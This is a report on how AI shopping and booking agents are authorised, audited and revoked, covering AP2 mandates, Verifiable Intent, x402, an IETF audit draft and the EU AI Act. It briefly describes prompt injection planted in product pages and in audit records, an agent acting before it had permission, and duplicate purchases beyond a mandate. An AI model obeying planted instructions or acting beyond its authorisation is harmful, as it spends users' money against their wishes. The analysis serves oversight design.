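All these schemes work best when one person gives one agent a task. But a company's stock-ordering agent may start by itself every night, long after the employee who set it up has left. The company can then be the principal, and a court can hold it responsible even if no individual approved a particular order. Reece's definition allows for this by including any "ultimately-accountable entity" as well as a human.

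Agents that serve several people are harder to tie to a responsible person. If two travellers share an assistant and one withdraws permission, the assistant should keep only the authority that the other granted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as a network. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of permission remains valid. This keeps useful agents running, but one person's withdrawal may not stop them.

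A group may refuse to deal with agents at all. A web standards group banned non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable individual, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). At the same meeting, Vouched demonstrated the framework that became KYA-OS. A ban is simple but hard to enforce against an agent that uses its owner's email account.

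The law could also create principals that no person owns or runs. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Argentina's president proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would run, with human shareholders optional. An agent could present a valid credential from such a corporation, with every signature in the chain correct. The airline would then have a legal entity to sue, but the traveller might find no person who had made the decision and no assets to pay for the damage.

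## Human authorisation in payment protocols

Payment protocols go further than other agent standards in requiring a person's permission for a transaction. Under Google's AP2, a merchant must see a valid mandate, the signed record of what the user allowed, before completing an agent's order. A tool call in MCP includes no such record. But an AP2 user can sign either for an exact basket of goods or for a set of conditions under which the agent makes a purchase days later. Signing for conditions leaves the agent much more to decide.

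### Roles and mandates in AP2

The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026. It divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order.
- The merchant supplies the order and answers for its price and contents.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
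- The merchant payment processor takes the payment on the merchant's behalf.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code, not on a language model, and so must the checks that the other roles perform. One company may play several or all of the five roles.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how much it pays and from which account. A closed mandate authorises one final purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a later one.

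| Mandate | Signatures with the user present | Signatures with the user absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | User signs the closed mandate | User signs the open mandate, agent signs the closed one | Merchant |
| Payment | User signs the closed mandate | User signs the open mandate, agent signs the closed one | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

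In payment protocols, "user signs" can mean two things. In one model, an outside issuer gives the user a credential, and the user signs with their own key. In the other, the company that supplies the agent shows the user the terms and then signs with the company's key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires that company to keep its key inaccessible to the agent, but merchants and banks still have to trust the company's claim that the user agreed.

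The first version of AP2, from September 2025, had three mandates. According to the older documentation, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an intent mandate set out the conditions for a purchase made in the user's absence, and a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact basket. A payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The intent and cart mandates have in effect become the open and closed checkout mandates. The payment mandate has changed more, from a signal about the purchase into a permission with its own limits.

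### Buying shoes with the user present

A user asks an agent for running shoes and stays to approve the order.

1. The agent compares shops and fills a basket at one of them, with shoes at $109 and delivery at $6.
2. The merchant signs the order, which fixes its contents and the total of $115.
3. The agent picks one of the cards in the user's wallet and drafts both mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows the terms. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the user's key signs.
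5. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a token that works only for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, the processor checks the token, and both return receipts.

Each mandate contains a hash of the signed order, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes. If someone raised the price to $135 after the user approved, the merchant's check would fail. A thief who stole the payment mandate could not use it for a different order. But the check would still pass if the user had approved shoes half a size too small without noticing.

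According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout could often replace this whole procedure. When the user is present, their step is much the same as clicking "buy", and AP2 mainly adds a record that others can check later.

### The same shoes with the user absent

A user might want an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120, from either of two named shops, within seven days, without asking the user to approve the final order. The agent has to state its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it.

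AP2 has standard conditions for merchants, amounts, dates and products, but it identifies products by number, so no standard condition can express "running shoes". The agent has to turn the phrase into a list, such as three models in the user's size, before the user signs. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
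|---|---|---|
| A listed pair from a named shop, $109 with delivery, on day three | Passes | It meets every condition |
| The same pair at $115, plus $8 for delivery | Fails | The total is $123 |
| A listed pair for $80 from a third shop | Fails | The user did not name that shop |
| A new model for $60 from a named shop | Fails | Its number is not on the list |
| A listed pair and some socks | Fails | The order has an extra item |
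| A listed pair on day eight | Fails | The mandate has expired |
| A listed pair for $119, when the other named shop charges $85 | Passes | No condition requires the lower price |
| Walking shoes that the agent listed by mistake | Passes | The number matches the list |
| A listed pair that the shop will not take back | Passes | AP2 has no standard condition on returns |
| A listed pair on day five, after the user bought shoes in town on day four | Passes | The user forgot to cancel |

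Two of the failures are purchases the user might have welcomed, and the last four rows are ones the user would probably regret. Better conditions could fix some of these cases. AP2 lets others define new conditions, and a merchant or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition MUST treat it as failed, so it cannot skip new ones. But no list of conditions will cover everything a person would notice in a shop.

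If there is doubt about a purchase, the wallet or merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order. This safeguard is useful, but a merchant that uses it risks losing the sale.

The $120 limit also needs protection against the agent buying twice. AP2 has a rule against the shopping agent signing a second purchase under the same open mandate before it has a receipt rejecting the first. The wallet, the card network and the processor are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping purchases. If the agent broke the rule and both shops accepted an order, the user could owe up to $240. The same problem arises when two agents each hold the traveller's full £700 limit.

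The limit itself creates subtler risks. AP2 keeps the user's maximum price out of the checkout mandate, so an ordinary shop does not see it, but the payment processor does. A merchant that processes its own payments could therefore learn that the user would pay $120 and have little reason to offer a discount. The limit's format could also cause errors, because AP2 defines it in cents, which makes $120 "12000", but one example in the documentation gives a limit as "100.50". A processor that mistook cents for dollars would allow payments of up to a hundred times the user's limit.

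The standard does not yet let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another. Version 0.2 defers this feature, so it does not cover the three-agent flight booking in the previous section.

### What the signature proves

A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed particular terms and that nobody has changed them since. To conclude that a particular person agreed, a merchant must also trust whoever connected the key to that person. The records show what the terms contained, but the user saw those terms only if the trusted surface displayed them faithfully. The specification's claim that the records can serve in a dispute as evidence of what the user saw is therefore a little too strong.

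A signature also does not show that the user read or understood the terms. The screen could show three product numbers and titles, and a user tired of approving requests might not check that all three are running shoes.

The agent may also have drafted the terms under the influence of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product page. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent these attacks, and they treat every agent as a possible attacker. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2's first version, points out that mandates protect a transaction's execution but not the reasoning that produced it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that, in version 0.2, valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

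AP2 is designed to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. The agent might choose the worst of the three pairs of shoes, but it should not be able to spend $500 or pay a stranger. This protection is real, but only as good as the limits. When the user is present, the only limit may be how carefully they check the final screen.

### Where other designs put the human decision

Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent (VI)* with Google and published it in March 2026. Its structure is close to AP2's. It has an immediate mode, in which the user signs the final order, and an autonomous mode, in which the user signs limits and the agent signs the order. In both modes, the user signs with a key on their device. The user's permission lasts about 15 minutes in immediate mode and between 24 hours and 30 days in autonomous mode. The agent's signature in autonomous mode lasts about five minutes.

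Under Verifiable Intent, software can enforce conditions on the amount, payee and merchant. Brand, colour and size are only informational, so the wrong size would not by itself make a purchase fail. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, adds that merchants can use the record to judge whether to ask the user for further confirmation. This leaves the last human check to the merchant's discretion.

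OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (unrelated to IBM's ACP) in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT and similar applications. In the version first published, the buyer confirms the final order in the application, which then sends the merchant a payment token that only that merchant can use, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The protocol doesn't require a signature from the buyer's own key, so the merchant has to trust that the application asked the buyer. AP2 allows much the same arrangement when the agent's supplier signs for the user.

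Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly helps merchants tell agents from unknown bots by having the agents sign their requests. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that registration with a card network does not by itself give merchants portable proof of who the agent's principal is or what that principal authorised. The human decision therefore happens in the agent's application or the bank's, and the merchant has to trust that it happened.

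x402, which came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has no human step. It uses "402 Payment Required", a web error code that had been almost unused for decades. An agent asks for some data, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent signs a transfer of digital dollars. A company called a facilitator puts the transfer on a blockchain and pays the fee. The person's decision comes earlier, when they put money in the agent's wallet. If the wallet holds $5, the agent can lose $5, which may be a perfectly sensible way to buy data at a fraction of a cent per request. With $5,000 in the wallet, the same design would be reckless.

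These designs can also work together. AP2's published examples include an x402 payment that the agent makes under conditions the user has signed, which adds a human decision that x402 lacks. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. If merchants accept several, agent developers will be able to choose how much human involvement a given purchase requires.

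### FIDO's work and the evidence of use

Google and Mastercard have handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments and agent authentication groups are to develop them. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates a user's permission and Verifiable Intent proves it. The two overlap more than this suggests, since both use signed mandates, let an agent complete a purchase under conditions set earlier, and specify how to check the chain of signatures. FIDO will have to reconcile their differences, including whether a permission has a standard time limit and whether an agent's supplier may sign for the user.

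FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need verifiable human authorisation and limits, which an open mandate could supply. FIDO's leaders are not trying to have a person present for every purchase.

A wallet or payment processor can check that a single payment is below the signed limit of $120, but the signed limit does not show how much the agent has already spent through other companies. A draft framework from EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies could register a consumer's permission and update it after each purchase. That would help with monthly budgets, and probably with the double purchase of shoes, but it would also create a detailed record of what people intend to buy.

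Little evidence exists yet about how these protocols work in practice. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But in August 2026 Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment was available.

Agents are buying things. In announcements cited by Birch, Visa reported live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and Meta said that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase above $200. Both companies have products to promote, and the announcements do not include how often a person approved the final order.

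x402 is the exception, because its payments are public. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, between September 2025 and June 2026. They came to $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21 per cent of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a provably closed loop. Another 64 per cent were between wallets in the same linked group, which could be harmless bookkeeping but is not evidence of customers.

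At most $20.3 million of the payments could be genuine, and the researchers could trace only about $188,000 to a named service. The protocol with no human step has the most recorded payments, but its real use is probably much smaller than the recorded total.

### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

None of these protocols specifies who bears the loss when a payment is disputed. AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence for deciding this, but its specification does not cover how disputes are handled. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also excludes dispute handling and legal compliance. Existing law therefore applies, though it was written with people in mind.

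In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used a stolen card, the customer usually loses at most €50, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank has to show that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent.

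The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the bank must tie this proof to a specific amount and payee.

A closed mandate fits this rule well because it includes the final price and the shop when the user signs it. An open mandate fits badly because the user signs before either is known. One possible solution is to treat the purchase like a subscription, where the customer authenticates once and the merchant starts later payments. The customer can then claim a refund within eight weeks if the original permission gave no exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who had signed a $120 limit would struggle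 to argue that a $119 charge was unexpected. It is also unclear whether a payment triggered by the buyer's own agent counts as one the merchant started.

Liability under US law depends more on whether the person making the payment had authority. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from a stolen card to $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and usually to $500 after that. These limits do not apply to payments made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card. According to the official commentary, if a consumer lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. For credit cards, federal law caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had real or apparent authority.

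These rules refer to persons, and how they apply to software is unsettled. If courts treat an agent like the relative with the borrowed card, someone whose agent overspends could be worse off than someone whose card was stolen. A mandate would at least show that the agent had exceeded its limit and that another company had failed to check. But Regulation E does not mention mandates or require banks to enforce them.

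EU and US payment law offers little help to the user who regrets buying the shoes in the table, because the purchases were within the terms the user signed. A clear record may even weaken the user's position by helping the bank show that the payment was authorised. The user's best remedy is probably to return the shoes. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, whatever the shop's policy, while Americans depend more on that policy. Payments made with x402 have no card-style chargeback, so a buyer has to ask the seller for a refund.

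Card networks set the rules for how banks and merchants divide the remaining losses. In online card payments, the merchant usually bears the cost of fraud, but the bank usually bears it if it authenticated the buyer. The networks could make a similar rule for payments with valid mandates, which would give merchants a strong reason to demand them. Joerges made a related point about the Long Island bridges, arguing that a design's power often comes from the rules around it.

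### Safer delegation or a weaker human step

Whether letting agents make purchases in the user's absence weakens human control depends on what people would do otherwise. NIST's staff found that people commonly share their passwords with agents. An agent with a password or a card number can spend whatever the account allows, so signed limits that merchants and wallets enforce would be a large improvement. But if people would otherwise approve each order, an open mandate clearly loosens their control, because they decide earlier, with less information, and the agent makes the final choice.

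Many people still seem reluctant to let agents pay on their behalf. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise payments. Mastercard found that only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The surveys asked different questions, and attitudes could change quickly once agents save people money. Still, the results suggest that companies are building systems for agents to pay while the user is absent before most users have asked for them.

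The first version of AP2 already had intent mandates. Version 0.2 specified in detail how an agent signs the final purchase itself, but set almost no limits on how broad the permission can be. An open mandate MUST name the agent's key, but a spending limit and an expiry date are optional. The specification recommends the shortest practical expiry period, and its sample mandates last one hour. A shopping application SHOULD let users manage their active mandates, but it can conform to AP2 without offering a way to cancel one.

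A narrow mandate for a cheap, returnable product probably makes delegation safer than it is now. A mandate for anything at any price would also conform to AP2, but it would leave the user who signed it with very little control. The FIDO Alliance could rule this out by requiring a maximum amount, an expiry date and a working way to cancel. This would be easy while AP2 has few real users, but much harder once merchants and wallets are processing large numbers of unlimited mandates.

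## Records that show who authorised what

An AP2 mandate records what a user allowed an agent to buy, but the current version doesn't cover agents that pass an order on to other agents. If three companies' agents handle a booking and the result is wrong, someone has to work out what happened from the companies' own records.

Those records are usually logs, files in which a system notes each event as it happens. An airline's log might contain the line "10:14:07, ticket issued, £840, account 5521". This entry is enough to trace a technical fault or count sales. But account 5521 might belong to a travel agency, and the line doesn't show who wanted the ticket, what that person had allowed, or which agents the request passed through. The agency will have its own log, with its own reference numbers.

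Other systems hold some of the missing information. Tracing tools follow a request from one program to the next, and authorisation servers record which tokens they issued. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argued that companies have no common way to link these records, so an investigator may be unable to tell who started an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed.

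### How the auditing architecture works

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to link them. In their September draft, each party records its own part, so nobody has to watch the whole chain. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records what it did and what authority it passed on. The service at the end, such as the airline, records the request as it arrived, even if the agent reports having sent something different.

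The draft has four types of record:

- Interaction records cover prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- Action records cover what an agent did to an outside system, such as creating a calendar event.
- Delegation records cover who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records cover changes in an agent's permissions, such as a new approval, a narrower limit or a cancellation.

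The authorisation records, read in chronological order, show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The draft's samples show why this is useful, though probably by accident. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the user approves permission to change the calendar at 10:02. Each record looks normal by itself, but an auditor who compared them would find that the agent acted two minutes before it had permission.

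Records from different companies can be compared like this only if something connects them, which Kühlewind and Birkholz call the audit context. It is sent with each request, in a web header or inside the access token, and contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the event that led to the request, and the names of the acting agent and the party it acts for. Each company copies these details into its records. An auditor can then collect all the records with the same job identifier and follow the references back to the user's original request.

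The audit context shows which records belong together, but not whether they can be trusted. Attestation helps by giving evidence of where a record came from. In the weakest form, an agent signs its own record. In the strongest, a security chip measures the software running on a machine and signs the result, and a separate verifier compares that measurement with the one expected for the correct software. This check can expose a company that has secretly altered its recording program, but it can't show that an unaltered agent made a sensible decision.

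A transparency log makes it hard to rewrite or deny a record. The log only accepts additions, and it issues a receipt for each one. Such logs commonly use a hash tree, which computes a short code for every record, then a code for each pair of codes, and so on until a single code covers the whole log. Changing any record would change that final code. In a log of a million records, about 20 codes are enough to prove that a particular record is included. But the log does not stop a company from registering a false record.

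The audit store keeps the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate it from the agent because an agent's records of its own actions can be useful, but outsiders can't rely on them alone as proof, since the agent's operator could later dispute them. The auditor then compares the records with what the user wanted and what the agent was allowed to do.

### The cheap flight that became business class

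In one of the draft's examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and has no way to tell whose agent was at fault.

Suppose the user asked for economy class at no more than £310. The table shows what the records would contain if just one of the three agents had made the mistake.

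| Agent at fault | User's agent asked for | Agency's agent asked for | Airline's agent booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Business | Business | Business |
| The agency's | Economy, up to £310 | Business | Business |
| The airline's | Economy, up to £310 | Economy, up to £310 | Business |

The auditor starts with the interaction record of the user's request and looks for the first step that doesn't match that request. If the user's agent was at fault, its request to the agency was already for business class. If the agency's agent was at fault, the request it sent differs from the one it received. If the airline's agent was at fault, the airline's record of the ticket it issued differs from the agency's request.

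This works only if the records are detailed enough. The draft's sample delegation record contains a general permission to send email and an expiry time. An equivalent record with the permission "may book flights" would be the same in all three cases. To find the fault, the auditor would need either exact limits, such as the cabin and price, or the messages the agents sent each other.

The companies' records may also conflict. The user's agent might have recorded a request for economy while the agency's agent recorded one for business class. A copy of the request signed by the user's agent would show which record was correct. Entries in a transparency log would help less, but they would show that neither company had rewritten its record after the user complained.

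The user's own words may be the weakest evidence, because no record can show a preference that the user never expressed. In the draft's version, the user asks only for a "cheap" flight. Booking business class is clearly a mistake, but booking a ticket that can't be cancelled may not be, since cheap tickets often can't be cancelled.

### The proposal's path at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz published the first version of their draft in May 2026 and asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes such sessions as initial discussions of a topic. The request named a third supporter, Pam Dingle of Microsoft, and listed six existing IETF groups whose work overlapped with the proposal.

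The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history doesn't include a reason. A general lack of interest in agents seems unlikely, since the IETF held a session on agent communication protocols later that month. The overlap with six other groups may have been a problem, but that is a guess.

The proposal got its session at the IETF meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November, and Flanagan describes it as one of several there on identifying agents. The agenda listed cases from consumers and cloud providers, then half an hour of open discussion about what a working group should do, and finally questions to the room. By early December, neither minutes nor a decision appeared to be public.

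Even a favourable show of hands at the July session would have been only a first step. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describes the shows of hands as non-binding, with consensus still to be confirmed by email. The auditing draft remains the work of two individuals, and others have published rival designs. For example, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a separate set of audit records and a package of evidence for regulators.

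Auditing is therefore at least as unsettled as identity and delegation. The design is still wide open to influence, but companies are deploying agents without a common way to link their records. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal in May, raised the problem of chains in which some steps use cookies, fixed keys or a company's own tokens instead of OAuth. Such steps are common in older systems, so a design that worked only with OAuth would leave gaps in many chains.

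### Weak points in the design

The architecture is for finding out afterwards what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz put real-time enforcement outside its scope, though they think the same records might support it. An AP2 spending limit could have stopped an £840 ticket before the user paid. Audit records would only help the user argue for a refund, although companies might take more care if they knew someone could trace their mistakes.

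Attestation and transparency logging are also optional. The draft lets an auditing system use either, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be. Another passage describes both as normal for records of consequential actions but doesn't define "consequential". Companies will probably leave out the more expensive parts unless a customer, insurer or law requires them.

The draft is similarly flexible about who keeps the records. It calls for an independent auditing service, but also allows the company that runs an agent to keep that agent's records. Agents can even keep their own records and send each other copies, which is simpler and needs no outside company. If one company later changed its records, they would no longer match its partner's copy, so this arrangement offers some protection unless the two companies collude.

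*EP Architecture* (2026), another draft on evidence about agents, similarly says that a log that an operator controls can be useful in daily work, but outsiders can't rely on it as evidence if the operator is dishonest. The draft accepts that ordinary logs are enough when everything happens within one trusted organisation, so an employer investigating its own stock-ordering agent probably doesn't need a transparency log.

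Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge three problems that their design can't solve. A service may refuse to record what it did, all the operators may collude, or the model behind the agent may have the wrong aims. In the last case, good records would document the harm without preventing it.

Detailed records also expose the people they are meant to protect. In one of Flanagan's examples, the instructions for booking a flight reveal a job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer. Others could also connect the records by using the same identifier an auditor relies on.

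Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. A transparency log could hold only a hash of each conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. Companies could encrypt the job identifier so that only chosen auditors could read it, or use a different identifier with each service. At a company's boundary, an opaque code could replace the list of earlier agents.

Each of these protections has a drawback. Even a hash shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. If a company deletes the text to protect the user's privacy, no one can use the hash to find out what the user asked for. And if only one company can translate the opaque code, the auditor needs that company's cooperation, which may be hard to get if the company was at fault.

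### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Companies might adopt such records because the law requires them to. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Other articles require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months.

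The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The duty would normally cover an agent that filters job applications but not one that books holidays, so Article 12 would not help the user with the business-class ticket.

Under the original Act, the duty would have applied from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies will therefore have deployed many agents before the duty takes effect.

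Article 12 also requires less than the auditing architecture offers. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Those logs must record the period of each use and who checked the results. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require a record of who delegated what to whom, a transparency log or an independent store. An employer could probably comply with a good internal log that nobody could link to the logs of its suppliers' agents.

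A protocol could make compliance with Article 12 easier by supplying a common format and the links between companies, but it couldn't satisfy the article by itself. The duty applies to a whole AI system, and some relevant events, such as a gradual decline in accuracy, may never appear in a message between agents. This limited role fits the charter Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed in May, under which the working group would supply technical building blocks but not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks.

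European standards bodies write harmonised standards for the Act at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. An IETF document has no such effect, although a European standard could refer to it. Whether delegation records become normal practice in Europe may therefore depend more on the European standards bodies than on the IETF.

### Who would read the records

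Good records are of little use to someone who can't see them. The user in the flight example has the strongest reason to check the records, but the agency and the airline hold the important evidence. EU data protection law would entitle the user to a copy of their own personal data, normally within a month, but not necessarily to all the messages between the agents. A court could order the companies to produce more, but going to court is rarely worth the cost for one ticket.

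Regulators have stronger powers in the areas they cover. Under the AI Act, a national authority can require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over the logs it controls. But a chain of agents may cross several countries and involve companies that the authority doesn't supervise. Kühlewind and Birkholz list an auditor interface with access controls as optional future work, but leave open who would authorise the auditors. Sato's draft goes further by defining categories of auditor.

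The volume of records is also a problem. If planning a trip takes 200 calls and each produces one record, 10,000 trips a day would produce 2 million records. A person who spent ten seconds on each would read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 700 people.

An investigation that starts with a complaint is far easier, because investigators can use the job identifier to find the 200 records that matter. Harm that nobody notices is harder to find. Ordinary software could check every record for simple faults, such as an action that exceeded a permission or a reference to a missing event. Judging whether a ticket matched what someone meant by "cheap" would need a person or another AI model. A model could read far more records than a person, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent it was checking, and an attacker could plant instructions for it in the records.

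Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site, are an encouraging precedent. After attackers obtained false certificates for Google and other sites in 2011, engineers developed public logs of certificates, and in 2018 Chrome began rejecting new certificates that weren't in them. The logs now hold billions of entries. Hardly anyone reads them directly, but website owners can use software to watch for certificates they never requested.

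Agent records would be harder to monitor in this way. Certificates are public and have a standard format, and a website's owner can easily recognise a false one. Agent records are mostly private, and a suspicious entry may make sense only alongside records that another company holds. The large companies that run the agents are best placed to read the records in bulk, but they may have little reason to publicise their own mistakes. Consumer groups and insurers have more reason to look, but would need a legal right or a contract to get access.

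## Central registries or decentralised trust

Good records may show that an agent has been making fraudulent bookings, but it will keep making them until someone cuts it off. Whether anyone can depends on how agents find one another and why they trust what they find.

Suppose the traveller's agent wants a hotel in Lisbon and doesn't yet know of one. Several outsiders could stop it from reaching a particular hotel:

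1. The agent searches a registry, which is a directory of agents or tools. The registry's operator decides which hotels appear, and in what order.
2. The agent looks up the hotel's domain name. The company that sold the hotel this name can suspend it.
3. The agent checks the hotel's certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that domain. The issuer can revoke the certificate, and the maker of the agent's software can stop trusting the issuer.
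4. The agent sends the hotel a request. The hotel can refuse it, and so can a network company that filters the hotel's traffic.

Network companies already make such decisions. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, keeps a list of bots whose operators it has verified. In August 2025 it took the AI search company Perplexity off the list, accusing it of disguising its crawlers to get into sites that had banned them. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

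The maker of the traveller's agent may also steer users towards tools in its own store. OpenAI reviews apps before listing them in ChatGPT, even though developers build them on MCP, which anyone may use.

### Who can list an agent, and who can remove it

The maintainers of MCP opened the MCP Registry, a central catalogue of MCP servers, as a preview in September 2025. Publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or a domain name, so a stranger can't list a server under the calendar company's name. The maintainers can remove spam, malware and impersonators. But the registry holds only descriptions of servers, while their code is in public libraries such as npm. Other catalogues copy the list, and a host can connect to an unlisted server. Removing a dangerous server from the registry therefore hides it from new users, but existing users can still use it.

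Agentic Resource Discovery covers the search itself. Branscombe reports that people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote it, with contributions from eight other companies, including Nvidia, Salesforce and the domain seller GoDaddy. The operator of a popular discovery service could hide a dangerous agent from most of its potential victims, or a competitor from most of its potential customers, but could not cut off an agent from callers who already had its address.

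ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier built on a web address. If the identifier contains "hotel.example", other agents fetch a file containing the hotel's public key from that website. No central body issues these identifiers, and the hotel can withdraw one by deleting the file. But the hotel's web host could also delete the file, and whoever controls the domain name could make it unreachable, so ANP still depends on the organisations that control access to the domain name system.

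ERC-8004 goes further by keeping its registries on the Ethereum blockchain, which thousands of computers maintain jointly. One holds agents' identities, another holds ratings from their clients, and a third holds the results of outside checks. Anyone who pays the network's fee can register an agent, and the standard has no function that lets an outsider delete it. Bad ratings are supposed to steer people away, but the draft warns that one person can pose as many satisfied clients. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy a well-rated agent along with its ratings.

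| System | Who can list | Who can remove | What still works after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a domain | The registry's maintainers | Installed copies and direct connections |
| ANP | Anyone with space on a web domain | The domain's holder, its host or the domain's seller | The same software under a new domain |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | No outsider | Not applicable |

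### Stopping an agent and abusing the power to stop it

A trust root is the party or key that others rely on as the starting point for checking identities and signatures. Suppose attackers take over a travel agency's AI agent and start booking rooms at 1,000 hotels with stolen cards. If every hotel checks the same trust root for revocations every ten minutes, a single revocation will stop the agent at all of them within ten minutes of being issued. Without a common root, each hotel has to notice the fraud itself or hear about it from someone it trusts.

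The owner of that root could use the same power to cut off a rival's agent, and a government could order the owner to cut off an opposition party's. In February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to revoke Russia's ".ru" domain. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no process for taking sides. One organisation in California made that decision, though many people would think it was the right one.

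Tornado Cash is an example of the opposite problem. It is a set of programs on Ethereum that mixes payments to hide where they came from, and its developers had given up the ability to change its main programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder billions of dollars. Several companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked it. By that November, about 79 per cent of new blocks came through intermediaries that screened out sanctioned addresses. But Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a payment would wait only about a minute on average for a block that accepted it (12 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 57 seconds). In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody could own or control the programs. An agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because it needs a computer to run on and usually a model to call,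 but its entry in a blockchain registry might be just as hard to remove.

The trade-off is less strict than these cases suggest, because "decentralised" can describe several things. Many parties may share ownership of a system, operate its computers, or share the power to revoke. A blockchain registry can run on thousands of computers while a small group holds a key for rewriting the registry's code. A single company could also run a directory but need outsiders' consent to remove anyone.

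Splitting the power to revoke can reduce both dangers. Suppose a single organisation has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to revoke an innocent agent, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to act against a dangerous one. If revocation instead requires any four of seven such organisations to agree, and they act independently, each risk falls to about 0.3 per cent. ICANN protects the key at the top of the domain name system in a similar way, requiring at least three of seven officers to activate it. The risks fall less if the organisations are not independent. For example, seven American companies could all receive the same court order, or all make the same mistake because they relied on the same security report.

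### Open protocols and concentrated services

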